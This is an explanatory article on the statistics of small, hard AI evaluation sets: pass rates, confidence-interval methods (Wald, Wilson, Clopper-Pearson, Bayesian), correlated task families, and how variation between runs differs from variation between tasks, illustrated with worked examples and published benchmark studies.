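# Statistical power and selection effects in small sets of hard AI evaluation tasks

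## What a pass rate on a few dozen tasks estimates

An AI evaluation is a set of tasks that researchers use to measure what an AI model can do. A grader, usually a program, marks each attempt, and the main result is the pass rate, the share of attempts that pass. For years the best-known sets held hundreds or thousands of fairly short questions, many at school or exam level. The strongest models now pass nearly all of those, so claims about such models increasingly rest on small sets of very hard tasks, often a few dozen, which experts wrote or picked by hand. The conclusions a small set can support depend on its statistical power, which is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when that difference exists. They also depend on selection effects, which are distortions that come from the way tasks got into the set, for instance when its makers kept the tasks that earlier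 models failed.

Most hard evaluations take one of two forms. In a reasoning evaluation, the model works out the answer to a difficult question. In an agent evaluation, the model uses tools in a computer environment to work towards a goal over dozens or hundreds of steps. A run is one attempt by a model at one task.

FrontierMath Tier 4 tests reasoning in research-level mathematics and is maintained by the research group Epoch AI. According to the group's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the current version has 43 problems, and scores normally come from the 41 that are kept private. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. In each run, the model can reason and execute Python code within a limit of a million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). It must submit a short program that returns the answer, for which it earns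 either one point or none.

Agent evaluations are not much bigger. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) has 100 software tasks, each a short request for a change to a real code base that the model must explore. Its grader gives partial credit, while many sets allow only pass or fail. METR (2026), an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, has 228 tasks in its suite, but only 31 would take a skilled person eight hours or more. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) lists other small evaluations, including MLE-bench, with 75 machine learning competitions, and AIME, with 15 problems from a school mathematics contest.

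### Why the sets stay small

Hard tasks take a lot of expert time to create. Thirty-nine engineers worked on tasks for ExpertCrowd-SWE, and 17 of them wrote the final 100. Each author had to get a draft approved, build the environment, write a grader and solve the task themselves, with a median solution that changes 471 lines of code. A senior engineer then checked every task. Labelling by lawyers is also expensive, and Bowyer and colleagues cite an estimate of about $2 million for a set of 510 annotated contracts.

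To measure how hard a task is for people, evaluators must also pay people to attempt it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes contractors with about five years of relevant experience on average. METR has measured human times for only five of its 31 long tasks and relies on estimates for the other 26. The expense affects which tasks evaluators create, as well as how many. METR, quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, says that very few of its tasks penalize a single mistake, "in part to reduce the expected cost of collecting human baselines".

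Running the models also takes time. METR launches six runs of each task, about a thousand in all, and the process takes one to two weeks or longer per model, partly because infrastructure breaks and people must check suspicious runs. Vrdoljak and colleagues needed 3,495 scored runs to cover seven models, and the median run took 36 to 100 minutes of machine time, depending on the model. Doubling the number of tasks in a set like that doubles the cost of testing each model.

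### Fourteen passes out of forty

Suppose an evaluator has forty hard tasks and a model A. The tasks fall into three groups, though the evaluator does not know this.

| Number of tasks | A's pass probability on each | Passes to expect from one run of each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 9 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 |

A pass probability is the chance that a given model passes a given task on a fresh run. It can lie strictly between 0 and 1 because language models normally generate text partly at random, so the same model may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. The evaluator can't observe pass probabilities directly, only the results of runs. Here, one run of each of the 40 tasks gives 14 passes, so the pass rate, the observed share of passes, is 14/40, or 35%.

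That figure happens to equal A's average pass probability over the forty tasks. A second evaluator running the same model on the same tasks could easily count 12 or 17 passes.

Evaluators find a similar mixture of tasks that an agent always, sometimes or never passes. METR reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and passed the remaining third some of the time.

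A pass rate of 35% therefore estimates the average pass probability across tasks. It doesn't mean that A passes a task like these about one time in three, because none of the forty has a pass probability near 0.35. If the evaluator ran every task five times, A would pass about 20 of the forty at least once and about 6 every time. The evaluator could then report that A solves 49%, 35% or 16% of the set, depending on the counting rule. Real results vary in the same way. In the ExpertCrowd-SWE evaluation, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit on 27% of its runs, on 47 of the 100 tasks at least once in five runs, and on 9 tasks in all five.

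The standard error of an estimate, such as the 35% pass rate, is the typical distance between the estimate and the true value due to chance. It is one way to compute a confidence interval. A 95% confidence interval is a range produced by a method designed to capture the true value in 95% of repetitions of the whole exercise. People often misread this as a 95% chance that the one interval in a published table contains the true value. A method's coverage is the share of repetitions in which its intervals actually contain the true value, and it can fall below the intended 95%, especially on small sets of tasks.

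Power is the share of repeated evaluations that would detect a real difference of a given size. If model B is ten points better than model A and an evaluation has 30% power to detect that difference, about seven in ten repetitions will show no significant difference. Such a result is therefore very weak evidence that the models are equal. For this reason, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends calculating power to check whether an evaluation can test the hypothesis of interest.

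### Repeating the runs or replacing the tasks

All of these definitions lean on the word "repetition", and an evaluator can repeat an evaluation in two quite different ways.

One way to repeat the evaluation is to run A on the same forty tasks again. Only the runs are then random, and the true value is A's average pass probability on exactly these tasks. Estimating it answers the fixed-set question of how well A does on this set. The other way is to run A on forty new tasks of the same kind. Both the tasks and the runs are then random, and the true value for this population question is A's average pass probability over the whole population of such tasks.

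*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, calls accuracy on the fixed set "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy on the population "generalized accuracy". It analyses 22 models on three well-known sets. According to NIST's *New Report*, intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they also allow for the choice of tasks, and some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

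The interval over the choice of tasks can be much wider than the interval over reruns. Vrdoljak and colleagues computed both for their seven models. The scores were uncertain by 0.4 to 1.9 points either way over reruns of the same 100 tasks, and by 3.3 to 5.5 points over the choice of tasks.

Sometimes only the tasks in the fixed set matter. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a driving theory test with public questions, where a candidate needs to know only those questions. Famous open problems are another case. A model that settles one has done something remarkable, even with a sample size of one, because nobody expected it to succeed. Wang adds that this exception soon stops applying, because once models have begun to pass some of the tasks, a small hard set has to meet the same statistical standard as any other set.

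Most readers of a benchmark care about the population of questions it samples, which they cannot learn about by rerunning the same set. Wang imagines two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions deterministically, one getting 50 right and the other 52. Every rerun would reproduce that gap exactly. But if a model answers half of all such questions correctly, its score on random sets of 100 has a standard deviation of five questions, so a two-question lead is very weak evidence that one model is better.

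Evaluators sometimes treat narrow intervals from repeated runs as evidence that a result would hold on other tasks. *Multi-Step Tool-Calling over Korean Open Public APIs* (2026) reports narrow intervals from eight random seeds on a 145-task set and concludes that its improvements are robust "rather than an artifact of the small benchmark size". The improvements may well be real, but the intervals cover only variation between runs, and enough reruns would have produced equally narrow ones on a set of ten tasks.

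### There was no list to draw from

An opinion pollster can justify a margin of error by drawing names at random from a register of voters. Evaluators can draw tasks at random only when somebody already has a longer list. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) repeatedly drew 40 tasks at random from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source projects, and used the recorded results of 129 AI systems. A system's scores on these samples typically had a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. This figure has a clear meaning because the population is the 500 tasks and any of them could have been drawn.

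There is no complete list of hard mathematics problems or day-long engineering jobs to sample from. People who build a task set by hand start with what their experts can think of, then keep the tasks that they can grade, can afford and find hard enough. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles that introduced benchmarks, found that just 7.0% relied on random sampling alone, while 12.3% used only data that was readily available and another 27.0% used such data in part. After enlarging its task suite, METR judged that the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and attributed this to its lack of rigid selection criteria.

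The choice of tests can decide which model ranks first. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) compared more than 55 language models on SuperGLUE, a suite of eight tests. Across the 70 ways to pick four of the eight, six different models ranked first.

One can argue from this that an interval over hand-picked tasks is meaningless, because the calculation assumes a random draw. Miller acknowledges the assumption, describing the population behind an evaluation as "hypothetical, infinite, unseen". Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, makes a stronger objection: when a fixed rule excludes some items with certainty, no reweighting of the remaining items can account for the excluded ones. If the makers of a set leave out every task that needs a conversation with a colleague, adding a thousand tasks of the permitted kind will narrow the interval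 but provide no information about the excluded kind. Qiu's data show the effect of even a mild departure from random sampling. Giving each software project, rather than each task, an equal chance of selection shifted average scores by 3 to 4 points, and an interval centred on the shifted score does not correct for that.

The interval is still worth computing if the population is defined more modestly, as the tasks the same engineers could have written from the same instructions. Vrdoljak and colleagues describe their interval as showing how far a score would move on "a different but equally reasonable set of tasks". The variation in a model's results across the existing tasks is decent evidence of how much the score would change if the engineers wrote another hundred. A random draw would already leave this much uncertainty, and hand-picking adds errors of unknown size, so it should leave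 at least as much. The interval is not strictly a minimum, because deliberately spreading tasks over many topics can leave less uncertainty than a random draw. In Qiu's data, however, scores on forty tasks spread evenly over eight projects varied only about 4% less than scores on forty random tasks.

The second view, which treats the choice of tasks as random, is more useful to readers, provided the interval is used mainly to reject claims. If a model's lead disappears under this view, the evaluation has not established the lead beyond its own tasks. If the lead remains, it holds for tasks that the same people would write to the same brief. Any broader claim needs an argument about how the tasks were written and selected.

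### What a reader might want from 35%

If model A passes 14 of forty tasks with one run each, the safest conclusion is that it averages roughly 35% on those tasks, with some uncertainty from chance in the single runs. Readers usually want to conclude more. They may want to say that A would pass about a third of other tasks like these, which is the population question. They may also want to say that A beats model B, which passed 10, or that A remains below a threshold, such as 50%, at which a developer has promised extra safeguards. The last two claims depend on whether forty tasks give enough statistical power to distinguish A's pass rate from B's or from the threshold.

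A may be able to do some of the 26 tasks it failed. In the example, about six of them would be tasks that A passes on other runs. The other twenty could be beyond A, or they could have wrong answer keys that no model could satisfy, and the count of 14 passes would be the same in both cases.

The 35% pass rate depends as much on the mixture of tasks as on model A. If the twenty tasks that A never passes were replaced with twenty that it passes with probability 0.9, the same model's expected pass rate would rise from 35% to 80%.

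## Putting a confidence interval on a small pass rate

Model A passed 14 of 40 tasks, a pass rate of 35%, and there are several ways to calculate a 95% confidence interval for that rate. With thousands of tasks, the methods give almost identical intervals. With 40, they differ by a percentage point or two for pass rates near the middle of the scale, and when a model passes every task or none, the most common method gives an interval of zero width.

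All the standard formulas treat the forty results as independent draws with the same chance of a pass. This fits the population question if the model attempts each task once, because the chance of passing a randomly drawn task equals the population average, even if the tasks differ greatly in difficulty. If the model attempts each task five times, the two hundred results can't be treated as independent draws, because attempts at the same task share its difficulty.

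### Four formulas for the same forty results

Let k be the number of passes, n the number of tasks and p = k/n the pass rate.

The textbook method relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell-shaped normal curve. About 95% of that curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre, so the normal-approximation interval (also called the Wald interval) is

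p ± 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

If a model passes 14 of 40 tasks, the standard error of its pass rate is √(0.35 × 0.65 / 40) = 0.075, or 7.5 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval under the normal approximation runs from 20.2% to 49.8%.

This formula computes the standard error from the observed pass rate, as if that were the true value. If a model fails every task, p(1 − p) is zero, and the interval shrinks to a single point at 0%. The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, avoids this by testing each candidate value θ with the standard error that θ itself implies. A candidate stays in the interval if the observed rate is no more than z = 1.96 of those standard errors away, that is, if |p − θ| ≤ z√(θ(1 − θ)/n). Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in θ, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

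( p + z²/2n ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

For 14 of 40, this gives an interval of 22.1% to 50.5%. It is centred on 36.3% because the method pulls the estimate slightly towards one half.

The Clopper-Pearson interval, often called exact, uses the binomial probabilities of each count with no normal curve. Its lower end is the pass probability at which 14 or more passes would occur 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the one at which 14 or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time. Software finds both from the beta distribution, a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1:

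lower end = 2.5% point of Beta(k, n − k + 1); upper end = 97.5% point of Beta(k + 1, n − k)

The interval for model A is 20.6% to 51.7%. The coverage of this method never falls below 95% and is usually higher, so the intervals are wider than they need to be.

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution describing what the analyst believes about the pass probability before seeing any results. If the prior treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the distribution after k passes in n tasks is Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1), as though the analyst had added one pass and one failure to the data. The 95% interval runs from the 2.5% point of this distribution to the 97.5% point, here 22.1% to 50.6%. Given the prior, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies inside the interval.

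| Method | 14 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 20.2% to 49.8% | 0% to 0% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 22.1% to 50.5% | 0% to 8.8% | 91.2% to 100% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 20.6% to 51.7% | 0% to 8.8% | 91.2% to 100% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 22.1% to 50.6% | 0.1% to 8.6% | 91.4% to 99.9% |

In the first column, the normal-approximation interval just excludes 50%, while the other three just include it. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how such near misses affect coverage. When the true pass rate is 50% and n is 40, the normal-approximation interval contains it only 91.9% of the time. Much of the shortfall comes from the 14-pass result, which is one of the more likely counts at that rate and whose interval misses 50% by 0.2 points. The same happens at 26 passes.

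Adding tasks does not reliably improve coverage, which jumps up and down as the possible pass counts shift relative to the true pass rate. With a true rate of 50%, coverage is 95.1% at n = 17 and 90.4% at n = 18. For samples of 40 or fewer, Brown and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one with a slightly different prior. For larger samples, they suggest a method simple enough to do by hand: add two passes and two failures, then apply the textbook formula. For model A, this gives 16 passes out of 44 and an interval of 22.1% to 50.6%.

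### After zero passes, or forty

Very hard tasks often produce a score of zero, and a reader will want to know how good the model could still be. If its pass probability on a random task is θ, the chance that it fails n independent tasks in a row is (1 − θ)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of θ that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − θ)ⁿ = 0.05, so θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model passes none of 40 tasks, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on its pass rate is 7.2%. A model that passed more than 7.2% of such tasks on average would fail all 40 less than 5% of the time.

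This limit is one-sided, so the whole 5% risk of error is on the upper end. A two-sided interval allows 2.5% at each end, and replacing 0.05 with 0.025 gives 8.8%, the Clopper-Pearson figure in the table. The one-sided limit suits an evaluator who planned from the start to ask only how high the pass probability could be. An evaluator who reports two-sided intervals for every other score should report 8.8% here too, rather than switch to the tighter limit because the count was zero.

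A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same answer as the one-sided formula. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small θ the logarithm of 1 − θ is close to −θ, so the upper limit is about 3/n. With no passes in forty tasks, that is 7.5%. To show with 95% confidence that a model passes fewer than 1% of tasks of some kind, an evaluator needs to see no passes in about 300 of them. The two-sided limit is about 3.7/n.

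This limit holds even if some tasks are harder than others. On a fixed set of forty tasks with a given average pass probability, forty failures are most likely when every task has the same pass probability, so the limit is conservative when difficulty varies.

The same method gives a lower limit for a perfect score. After 40 passes out of 40, the one-sided lower limit is 92.8% and the two-sided one is 91.2%. On a set the size of the AIME mathematics contest, the two-sided exact interval for 15 passes out of 15 runs from 78% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues plotted error bars for models on one such contest and found that the textbook bars had zero width for some models and extended past the end of the scale for others.

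After zero passes, the Bayesian interval starts at 0.06% because it cuts off 2.5% of the probability at each end. It therefore excludes the possibility that the model can't do any such task, but this is due to the cut-off and not the data. The one-sided Bayesian interval starts at zero and has an upper limit of 7.0%.

### How often the intervals contain the truth

Bowyer and colleagues tested the methods on simulated results, for which the true pass probability is known. They drew 100 pass probabilities at random between 0 and 1. For each one, they generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 tasks), or 80,000 sets in all. They then computed intervals at confidence levels from 80% to 99.5% and counted how often each method's intervals contained the true probability.

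The textbook intervals covered the true pass rate less often than stated at every size. Even with 100 tasks, the nominal 95% interval covered it only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed results and measuring how much the average varies, also did badly. Like the textbook intervals, it gives a zero-width interval for a perfect score, because resampling forty passes always produces forty passes. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to their stated coverage throughout. The Clopper-Pearson interval had at least its stated coverage but was wider than necessary.

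Much of the textbook method's failure comes from the zero-width intervals it gives when a model passes none or all of the tasks. These intervals cannot contain a true pass rate between 0 and 1. If every such rate is equally likely, so is each of the n + 1 possible pass counts, and the two failing counts occur with probability 2/(n + 1). This alone limits average coverage to 50% with three tasks, 82% with ten and 94% with thirty.

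The design does favor the Bayesian interval, because the true values were drawn from the same uniform distribution that the interval uses as its prior. Its average coverage then matches the stated level by construction, so Bowyer and colleagues repeated the experiment with true values drawn from other distributions, and with true values fixed at 50%, 80% and 95%. On small sets the mismatched prior tended to make the Bayesian intervals too wide, which is less harmful than too narrow, and in general their coverage still did not fall below that of the textbook method. The Wilson interval uses no prior, so the match does not explain its good results in the main experiment.

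"Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints" recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for a single pass rate on independent tasks, and mainly Bayesian intervals for more complicated cases. Despite its title, the paper deliberately gives no sample size at which the textbook interval, based on the central limit theorem (CLT), becomes safe.

This conflicts with the advice of Miller, who recommends using the central limit theorem to compute standard errors and taking ±1.96 standard errors as the interval. But Miller makes the method conditional on "a large number of questions", and two of the three evaluations in the opening example have 2,500 and 5,000. The choice of method hardly matters at that scale. Even for 350 passes out of 1,000, Miller's interval and the Wilson interval differ by only about a tenth of a percentage point. The third evaluation, HumanEval, has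 just 164 programming questions, and Bowyer and colleagues would not use Miller's method there. For a few dozen tasks, their evidence should outweigh Miller's advice, because the Wilson interval is no harder to compute and never has zero width.

Arawjo (2026) later reached the same conclusion about small sets in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*. Arawjo built a software package called evalstats and chose its default methods by simulation. For pass-or-fail scores, the simulations used twelve true pass rates from 2% to 98%, as well as random subsets of real benchmark results. For sets of 15 to 100 tasks, Arawjo chose the Wilson interval for a single pass rate. Bootstrap intervals were overconfident in nearly every case, and Arawjo strongly advises against them below 100 tasks.

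The problem is worst for models with pass rates near 100%. A model with a pass probability of 0.95 on every task will pass all forty in about 13% of repetitions, and each time the textbook interval will be a single point at 100%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) reports that for high proportions and samples under 50, the textbook interval's coverage was often below 90% and sometimes as low as about 60%. The Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals had adequate coverage in the same tests.

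A confidence interval from a tiny sample can have good coverage and still be uninformative. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval for agents that operate a computer, and describes its coverage as close to nominal with as few as three runs. But one pass in three runs gives an interval from 6% to 79%, which is too wide to be of much use. The evalstats package reports no statistics below 15 tasks.

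### When tasks come in families

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a paper on another software package for evaluation statistics, points out that the Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals assume independent results. Hand-picked tasks often break that assumption, because an expert who has built one environment will usually write several tasks in it, and will often write variants of a good problem. These groups of tasks with a common template or theme are called task families, and results within a family tend to be correlated.

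Suppose model A's forty tasks form eight families of five, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.5. If the overall pass rate is 35%, A's chance of passing a task is about 68% if it passed another task in the same family and about 18% if it failed that other task. Because the first result partly predicts the second, the second adds less information than a result from a new family would.

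Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance of an average. For families of m tasks with correlation ρ, it is

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the forty tasks are equivalent to about 13 independent ones. The standard error grows by a factor of √3, from 7.5 to 13 points. A Wilson interval for 13.3 tasks runs from about 16% to 61%, instead of 22% to 51%.

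Adding more tasks to the same eight families would barely help, because the set could never give more information than 8/0.5 = 16 independent tasks. Adding new families would raise that limit.

Correlation between tasks in the same family also raises the upper limit on the pass rate after zero passes. If the tasks in a family always passed or failed together, forty failures would amount to eight independent ones, and the one-sided upper limit would be 31% instead of 7%. Bowyer and colleagues model grouped questions by drawing each family's pass probability from a beta distribution. Under that model, a correlation of 0.5 gives a limit of about 16%.

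Correlations between related tasks vary a great deal in practice. In GSM-Symbolic, which generates school mathematics problems by changing the names and numbers in a template, Qiu found a correlation of about 0.74 between variants for the one small model tested. In SWE-bench Verified, Qiu found a median correlation of only 0.034 between tasks from the same software project, across 129 systems. Forty tasks in eight families of five would be worth about 10 independent tasks at the first correlation and 35 at the second. Tasks that share a code base are evidently much less correlated than tasks that share a template, so an evaluator can't tell from the number of families alone how many independent tasks a set is worth.

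### Estimating the correlation from the same forty results

Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate the effect of families from the evaluation's own results. The calculation starts with the ordinary variance and adds a term for every pair of tasks in the same family:

SE² (clustered) = SE² (ordinary) + (1/n²) × the sum, over all ordered pairs of different tasks i and j in the same family, of (sᵢ − p)(sⱼ − p)

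Here s is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. A pair with matching results usually increases the sum, and a pair with one pass and one failure reduces it. Suppose A's 14 passes are split across the eight families as 5, 4, 3, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The clustered standard error is then 13.1 points, close to what a correlation of 0.5 would give. On DROP, a large reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one, 1.34 against 0.44.

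DROP has 588 passages, though, and the method needs many families to work well. With only eight, the estimate depends heavily on how the passes happen to be spread across them. If A's 14 passes were spread as 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1, the clustered standard error would be 3.1 points, less than half the ordinary figure. That small number would almost certainly be luck, because forty tasks in related groups can't provide more information about the population than forty independent ones unless results within a family are negatively correlated, which is hard to believe.

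Qiu tested a close variant of the method on real results. This variant resamples whole families of tasks instead of single tasks, as Chandrahas's package does. Each trial drew forty SWE-bench tasks from a limited number of software projects, and the target was the system's score on all 500 tasks.

| Projects × tasks from each | Coverage when resampling whole projects |
|---|---|
| 8 × 5 | 91% |
| 4 × 10 | 82% |
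| 2 × 20 | 53% |
| 1 × 40 | 0% |

With a single project there is nothing to resample, so the method gives an interval of zero width, as the textbook formula does after forty passes out of forty. The simplest small-sample correction replaces 1.96 with a larger multiplier, 2.36 for eight families, which widens A's interval from 9%–61% to 4%–66%. But every such correction still depends on the few families in the set.

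The better remedies use information from other sources. Qiu estimated the correlation from ten other systems' published results on the same tasks, then widened the ordinary interval by a factor of the square root of the design effect. Coverage on the concentrated SWE-bench samples rose to 94% or 95%. Results from three earlier systems predicted how much grouping would increase the spread of scores nearly as well as results from ten. The correlation varies between systems, so an estimate from other systems suits a typical system better than an unusual one.

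Bowyer and colleagues supply the missing information through a prior on how strongly results cluster. In their simulations of grouped questions, only a Bayesian model with an explicit family structure gave the right coverage on small sets, while ordinary and clustered standard errors did not. The simulated data came from that same model, which again favors it, although it still did well when they changed the distribution of true values. Qiu's approach is better supported for an evaluator who has results from earlier models. An evaluator without such results can at least report the interval under two or three plausible correlations.

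### Bars that show only one standard error

Many published charts show error bars that extend one standard error either side of the score. If the normal approximation holds, such a bar contains the true value about 68% of the time. Arawjo argues in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that readers assume these bars almost certainly contain the true value, and that developers who use them make the uncertainty look about half as large as it is.

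Suppose model B passes 21 of the forty tasks that A attempted. Bars of one standard error would run from 27% to 43% for A and from 45% to 60% for B. The gap between them looks like a clear win for B. The 95% Wilson intervals are 22% to 51% and 37% to 67%, which overlap widely, and a test that treats the two scores as independent gives a p-value of about 0.11. In other words, two equally good models would show a gap at least this large about one time in nine. (A comparison task by task may be sharper, since both models attempted the same forty.)

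Two 95% intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is significant, because intervals that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.006.

Uncertainty ranges are often unlabelled or vaguely labelled. Arawjo found that Scale AI reported scores "±" an unexplained number. He also found that Anthropic described its error bars as coming from bootstrap sampling within problems, but didn't give a confidence level or say whether the bars were standard errors. METR was the only organisation he found that drew 95% intervals and labelled them clearly.

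When a chart states that its bars are standard errors, a reader can roughly double them to get an approximate 95% interval, but that interval has all the faults of the textbook formula. For 39 passes out of 40, the standard error is 2.5 points, and doubling it gives a range from about 93% to 102%. The Wilson interval is 87% to 99.6%. Reports on small evaluations should therefore include the raw counts and the number of task families, so that readers can compute their own intervals.

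## Separating variation between runs from variation between tasks

Model A attempted each of the forty tasks once and passed 35% of them, with a standard error of 7.5 percentage points. Part of that error comes from chance in the runs and part from the choice of tasks. Repeating the same tasks reduces only the first part, so an evaluator who wants a more precise score needs to know how large each part is.

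### Where the 7.5 points come from

Suppose a model attempts each of n tasks k times, and let pᵢ be its pass probability on task i. On that one task, the share of passes in k independent runs has a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/k. A different task would have a different pᵢ. By the law of total variance, the variance of the result on a randomly chosen task is the variance of the pass probabilities plus the average variance within a task. Averaging over n independent tasks divides both parts by n:

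variance of the pass rate = B/n + W/(nk)

Here B is the variance of the pass probabilities between tasks, and W is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) within tasks. Miller derives the same split. If the population has the same mixture as A's forty tasks, then

B = (10 × 0.9² + 10 × 0.5² + 20 × 0²)/40 − 0.35² = 0.1425

W = (10 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 20 × 0)/40 = 0.085

B and W add up to 0.2275, which is also 0.35 × 0.65, so the textbook formula gives the right total from single runs even when B and W are unknown. For the fixed-set question, the tasks don't vary, so only the W term remains.

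| Runs of each task | Total runs | Standard error, population question | Standard error, fixed-set question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 7.5 points | 4.6 points |
| 2 | 80 | 6.8 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 200 | 6.3 | 2.1 |
| 8 | 320 | 6.2 | 1.6 |
| Unlimited | – | 6.0 | 0 |

Running each task eight times costs eight times as much as running it once and reduces the population standard error from 7.5 points to 6.2. More runs cannot reduce it below 6.0.

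An evaluator who treats the 320 results as independent will get a standard error of 2.7 points, less than half the correct figure. The correct standard error is the standard deviation of the n task averages divided by √n, where each task average is the mean of that task's runs. The spread of the task averages already includes both kinds of chance, so the evaluator doesn't have to estimate B and W separately. *InfraBench* (2026), which gives agents three runs at each of 12 infrastructure-management tasks, computes its standard errors this way.

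Estimating variation between runs separately from variation between tasks takes at least two runs per task. Two runs of task i disagree with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so W is half the expected share of tasks on which two runs disagree. For model A, two runs would disagree on about 7 of the 40 tasks.

### Another run or another task

With one run each, 64 tasks give a standard error of 6.0 points, the same as forty tasks with unlimited runs. For the population question, adding 24 tasks therefore reduces the error more than any number of reruns of the original forty. Spreading the 320 runs over 320 different tasks would reduce the error to 2.7 points.

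New tasks usually cost far more than new runs, though. For a fixed budget, the population standard error is smallest when

k = √( (W/B) × (cost of a new task / cost of a run) )

If a new task costs as much as 100 runs, the best plan for A's mixture is about eight runs per task. But the same task can be used to evaluate many models, and spreading its cost over 25 models reduces it to the equivalent of four runs per model. The best number of runs per task for each model then falls to one or two.

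The ratio of W to B depends on the set. In Miller's example, pass probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes W twice B. Running each task four times then halves the variance, and unlimited runs would remove two thirds of it. For A's mixture, unlimited runs would remove only 37%, because A fails half the tasks on every run.

Reruns are more valuable when comparing two models on the same tasks, because much of the difficulty is common to both models and cancels out. Wang found that variation between runs is then typically larger than variation between tasks. In one comparison of two training runs on SWE-bench Verified, variation between tasks contributed about a sixth as much to the standard error as variation between repeated runs.

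### Runs of the same task usually agree

In METR's data, runs by the same system on the same task agree more often than task length alone can explain. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, grouping together all the runs by one system on one task. If a system's chance of passing depended only on how long the task takes a person, and runs were independent given that time, about 60% of the groups would be all passes or all failures. The actual share was 83%.

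The gap can arise without one run influencing the next, because two tasks that each take a person an hour can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI, and every run of the same task shares its difficulty. Model A is a more extreme case. If each of its tasks had a pass probability of 0.35, all five runs would agree on 12% of them. With the actual mix of pass probabilities, they would agree on 66%.

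Nguyen and Fithian therefore add a correlation between runs to one of their statistical models, which gives less weight to each run when a system has many runs on a task. The 83% also averages over weak systems that fail nearly all the long tasks and strong ones that pass nearly all the short ones. Agreement is lower on tasks near the limit of a system's ability, as with GPT-5 on METR's tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, so an evaluator who picks such tasks should expect a larger W.

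### How much scores move when nothing changes

The largest rerun study of coding agents is *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026). They combined each of three open-weight models with each of two scaffolds. A scaffold, also called a harness, is the software that gives a model tools, runs its commands and returns the results. They ran each combination ten times at each of two temperatures (a setting that controls how random the generated text is) on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

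On 500 tasks, the gap between the best and worst of each configuration's ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points across the twelve configurations. The standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. It is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so a median configuration would have a standard deviation of about 5.3 points on forty similar tasks, slightly more than model A's 4.6.

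Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model deterministic, didn't remove the variation between runs. Small numerical differences in how servers process requests can change a word, and everything the model writes afterwards depends on that word. On one task, two runs at temperature zero produced the same first 93 tokens of reasoning, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first looked in a single file and ended in a broken patch, while the second searched a whole directory and fixed the bug. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce variance, because doing so changes the model under test and can turn variation between runs into variation between tasks, which reruns can't average out.

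The same instability is easier to see in small sets. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a full rerun of 15 customer-service tasks with the same model, scaffold and settings, also at temperature zero. The score rose from 11 passes (73%) to 13 (87%). *EvoWeb* (2026), which tests agents on 32 web applications and grades them between 0 and 1, ran several commercial models three times each. The standard deviation between runs was 0.004 for the steadiest model and about 0.025 for two others. *EvoWeb* notes that three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation.

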